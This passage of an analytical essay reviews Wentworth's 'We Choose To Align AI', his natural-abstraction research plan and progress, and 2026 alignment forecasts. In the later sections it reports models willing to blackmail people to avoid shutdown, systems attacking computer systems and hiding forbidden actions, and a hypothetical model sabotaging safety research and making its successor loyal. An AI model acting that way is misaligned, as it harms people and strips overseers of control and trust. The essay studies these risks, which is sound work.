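| "Death With Dignity" | 354 | 546 | 2nd |
| "Play to your outs" | 280 | 60 | Not on the final ballot |

Yudkowsky's post came second in the Review, so a post about attitude can do very well there. But his post also makes a grim forecast and argues at length about ethics and self-deception, so readers had more to return to. Nobody reviewed Ladish's post, which kept it off the ballot, but at least 31 later posts and comments link to it, including a collection of mental health resources for people worried about alignment. The most recent link is from August 2026.

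### Did the post change what anyone did?

There is little direct evidence that the post brought people into the field or kept them there, and nobody in the comments says it did so for them. The closest link to a gathering is a remark that people who attend Solstice, the rationalists' midwinter celebration, might recognise a melody in Tin's music, which is about Kennedy's speech rather than Wentworth's version of it. A post can encourage people who never mention it, and 280 karma suggests that quite a few were glad to have read this one. Whether any of them worked longer or better as a result is unknown.

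There is better evidence of how readers responded to "Death With Dignity", and it complicates Wentworth's view. One commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's post, together with a research report whose strategy they found unworkable, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A second said they had had the same experience and had decided to "somewhat radically re-orient" their life. A third, Aditya, had realised that he couldn't leave the problem to the experts. He didn't find the post demotivating and was rather happy at the thought of helping to save the world.

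Aditya sounds like the kind of person Wentworth describes, someone who hears terrible news and wants to get started. The other two seem to have changed careers because they learned that nobody had the problem under control, and neither mentions enjoying the difficulty. These three show that alarm can lead people to work on the problem as well as paralyse them. They can't show how readers reacted on average, because people who despaired were less likely to announce a new career in the comments.

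Deciding to help also doesn't guarantee that someone will stay. When another user asked about their plans, the first commenter said they would spend four days thinking about alignment to see whether they had any chance of making progress. They lived in Europe, knew of no organisations there that they could join, and expected alignment to remain a hobby.

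## Is alignment on course to be solved before 2030?

Wentworth's research is well behind the pace needed to solve alignment before 2030. He privately expected the core theory to take about three years, and after four he was still looking for its next major piece. Some other researchers are more hopeful, but they expect AI systems to do much of the remaining work.

### The method behind the deadline

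Wentworth doesn't explain in the 2022 post how anyone would solve alignment, but he had published a method a few weeks earlier in *The Plan*. In the fuller 2023 version, researchers would first clear up their confusions about agency and abstraction, until they could reliably read the concepts inside an AI. They would then look among those concepts for one that would make a good goal. Wentworth suspects that a capable AI contains a general-purpose process for finding ways to reach a goal. Researchers would finally "retarget the search" by editing that process to aim at the chosen concept.

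Wentworth thinks people can learn to read an AI's concepts because of natural abstraction, and his example of gas in a box shows how strong the effect can be. If an observer knows a molecule's velocity to one part in a trillion and each collision makes the error ten times bigger, the error is as big as the velocity after 12 collisions. A superintelligence with instruments a million times as precise could follow the molecule for only six more collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times every second. After that, both observers know only the quantities that collisions don't change, such as the gas's total energy.

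The energy of the gas is also a natural latent, because an observer can estimate it from many small regions of the gas. Wentworth hopes that trees, people and perhaps human values are natural in a similar way. This is a much bigger claim, since nobody has shown what would make an AI settle on the same concept of kindness as people do.

Wentworth wants exact mathematical definitions of such concepts because a powerful AI will exploit any gap in a loose one. He compares this to designing a device that mustn't leak secrets by radio. Engineers might ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever spy could still find subtler statistical patterns. If they instead ensure that the two have zero mutual information, which rules out every kind of statistical dependence, no spy can learn anything from the leak. He doesn't expect people to reach definitions this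 good by gradually improving today's AI systems, just as nobody could reach the Moon by improving the range of gliders.

### Wentworth's yearly reports

In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth said he had privately expected the work to take about eight years from late 2021, with three for the core theory, five for getting it to work in practice, and some overlap. Eight years from December 2021 ends in December 2029, just inside the post's deadline. "Doable" therefore matched his own estimate, although he called the estimate a gut feeling and expected things to go worse than it suggested.

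| End of year | Chance of success | Time estimates | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% | AGI in 10–15 years; his plan in about 8 | Starting to turn the theory of abstraction into algorithms |
| 2022 | Slightly higher | His plan in about 7 more years | Theory ahead of schedule, practice behind |
| 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Natural latents |
| 2024 | Below 50% | Self-improving AI in 2–3 years or about 10 | Failed image editor |
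| 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Next piece of theory unknown |

Wentworth had trouble putting the theory into practice from early on. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds by mid-2022, but didn't. He and a colleague tried the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and it "basically did not work". A test on a small image-generating network went better. He noted at the time that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, but he wasn't very worried because the gap was still small.

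In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell tried to cross that gap quickly by building an image editor. They planned to find the natural latents inside an image-generating network and let users change them, for example to move one person's head without altering the rest of the picture. After three to four months the editor still didn't work very well. They had learned little from the failure, and came to regard the project as a major mistake.

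Wentworth's optimism depended heavily on other researchers. In 2021 he predicted that the field would agree on its main questions and tools within about five years, which is about now. A year later he thought this was happening faster than expected, because he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had converged on roughly the same problem. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

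In a comment on that update, he warned against plans that depend on a "we" whose members won't follow them. This seems at odds with the title "We Choose To Align AI", but he allowed himself to count on things that other people would do anyway, and he thought the field's convergence was one of them. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on that convergence, and his odds of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. He didn't think this was hopeless, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

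In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and says that he and Lorell don't yet know what the next one will look like. Even for a gas, natural latents show little about what the law governing it is, though they might show that energy, particle number and volume belong in that law.

On Wentworth's original schedule, most of the theory would have been ready by the end of 2024. If five years of practical work started today, it would finish in late 2031. AI could shorten this, especially now that it can prove hard theorems, but someone still has to work out which theorems would help.

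### Is natural latents much progress?

One commenter on the 2025 update thought natural latents did not look like much progress. They compared Wentworth to the followers of Aristotle, whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to the most general principles. They felt Wentworth was lumping together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". A second commenter agreed, and guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to human understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought this went too far, and ranked Wentworth third among all thinkers on the philosophy of alignment.

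The theorems may well be correct but of little use for alignment. The image editor was a chance to show that they had practical value, and until some other application works, the critics have the stronger argument.

The second commenter also doubted the last step of the method. They imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food, and asked whether a neuroscientist could make one small change to this person's brain so that they spent much of that time on a particular problem in number theory. The islander would keep wondering why they were working on it, and a person who couldn't wonder about that probably couldn't do the mathematics. Another reader replied that people can already make good plans for goals they don't have by imagining that they have them. This suggests that the ability to plan is partly separate from the goal, at least for a few minutes. The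 commenter accepted this for short periods, but an aligned AI would have to keep its new goal permanently.

### What other researchers were doing in 2026

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have moved away from the complete understanding that Wentworth was hoping for. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully explain how models work, but now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

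Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving workable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. In 2022 Wentworth called this kind of translation nearly useless unless the text came with a clear mathematical structure. The tools may be good enough to catch many problems in today's models, but he wanted a method that would still work on a far more capable AI.

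Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks the problem is proving manageable. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he describes tests in which one AI tries to provoke another into behaving badly and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on these tests over six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added some fairly simple training data, this kind of behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests.

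Leike's methods, however, depend on people being able to read and understand what a model produces, and he says aligning a superintelligence, whose work people couldn't follow, is still unsolved. By December, Lindsey was worried that models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down. He also describes recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, so good test results in 2025 evidently didn't prevent serious misbehaviour in 2026.

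Leike proposes to align superintelligence by building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, making sure it is trustworthy, and letting it solve the rest. He thinks people could check its work because alignment research is their own field. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth objects using a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. A cleverer expert wouldn't help, because the client doesn't understand the request. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment to AI would be in the client's position.

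A reader of Leike's post worried about another problem, that thousands of copies of the same AI might all make the same mistake. Scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they make different ones. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks that are hard to score, although he thinks much of alignment research can be measured. His plan is more plausible than it was when Wentworth wrote "We Choose To Align AI", since AI now does a large share of research work, but it is still unclear whether people can tell good alignment research from bad.

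### One chance or many

An Anthropic researcher and readers of the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed about whether people will get more than one chance to align AI. One reader thought alignment was on track to be solved, because people can learn from badly behaved AI as engineers learn from a fallen bridge, and each aligned model can then help align the next, which will be only slightly smarter.

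The researcher agreed that this was the main hope and that current models were quite well aligned, but feared that one of them might sabotage safety research. A misaligned model too weak to take over could still help design its successor, make it loyal to itself, and leave the takeover to a later, smarter model. The sabotage might be as simple as reversing the sign of a number in an experiment. People could then have only one chance even if AI improved smoothly, because they would never notice the failure that mattered. The researcher still thought each scenario in the essay had less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe.

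In *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that once AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, he would change strategy and "slap something together" from whatever people understood by then. In December 2024 he guessed that the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models was overblown, and that progress would therefore stall within a year or so. Instead, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes capabilities still growing exponentially in March 2026, with alignment improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. If the excitement was justified, Wentworth estimated that AGI was two to three years away, which would mean between December 2026 and December 2027.

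Christiano invented the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems would run the world and people would be unable to stop them. That three-year period ends in November 2029, weeks before Wentworth's deadline.

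Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also gives a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling such a system, and he hopes AI will find the solution as it improves. Four years earlier, Wentworth had pointed to Christiano's work as a sign that the field was coming together.

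These forecasts depend partly on what people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international cooperation and heavy spending on safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI set an earlier deadline than Wentworth's. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a company co-founder. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years, by mid-2027. The team planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

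OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both leaders left. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued to pursue the idea there. In January 2026, with a year and a half of the original four years left, he wrote that the automated researcher was "in sight" but that aligning superintelligence was unsolved.

OpenAI's team had a large company behind it, but its deadline lasted only as long as the company's support. Wentworth depends on far fewer people and was still working on the problem four years after the post. But he can't buy the help that OpenAI could have given its team.

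### What would count as success

Progress toward Wentworth's deadline is hard to judge because the post doesn't define an aligned AI. Someone who only wanted today's systems to behave well in tests could argue that alignment was nearly solved by the end of 2025. Wentworth wouldn't accept this, since he has given only about a 10% chance that ordinary training, with people fixing problems as they appear, would be enough.

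Wentworth's own target has also changed. In 2021 he wanted an AI that correctly learned human values. By the end of 2022 he thought the first AIs smarter than people might need a different target, such as corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it. He decided the choice should depend on which targets an AI's concepts can naturally express. The change is sensible, but an AI that lets its owners correct it could pass one test and fail the other if the owners want something terrible.

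The milestone in Wentworth's reports that is easiest to check is a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained system tend to match the natural abstractions in the world around it. Mathematicians could verify a proof, and researchers could look for those structures in real networks. He had no such theorem at the end of 2025, and even with one, people would still have to choose a goal and get an AI to pursue it.

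A finished solution might be just as hard to recognise. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2030, nobody will have tested the solution on the kind of AI it is meant for. Even if a superintelligence exists by then, its good behaviour alone won't prove that the solution works.
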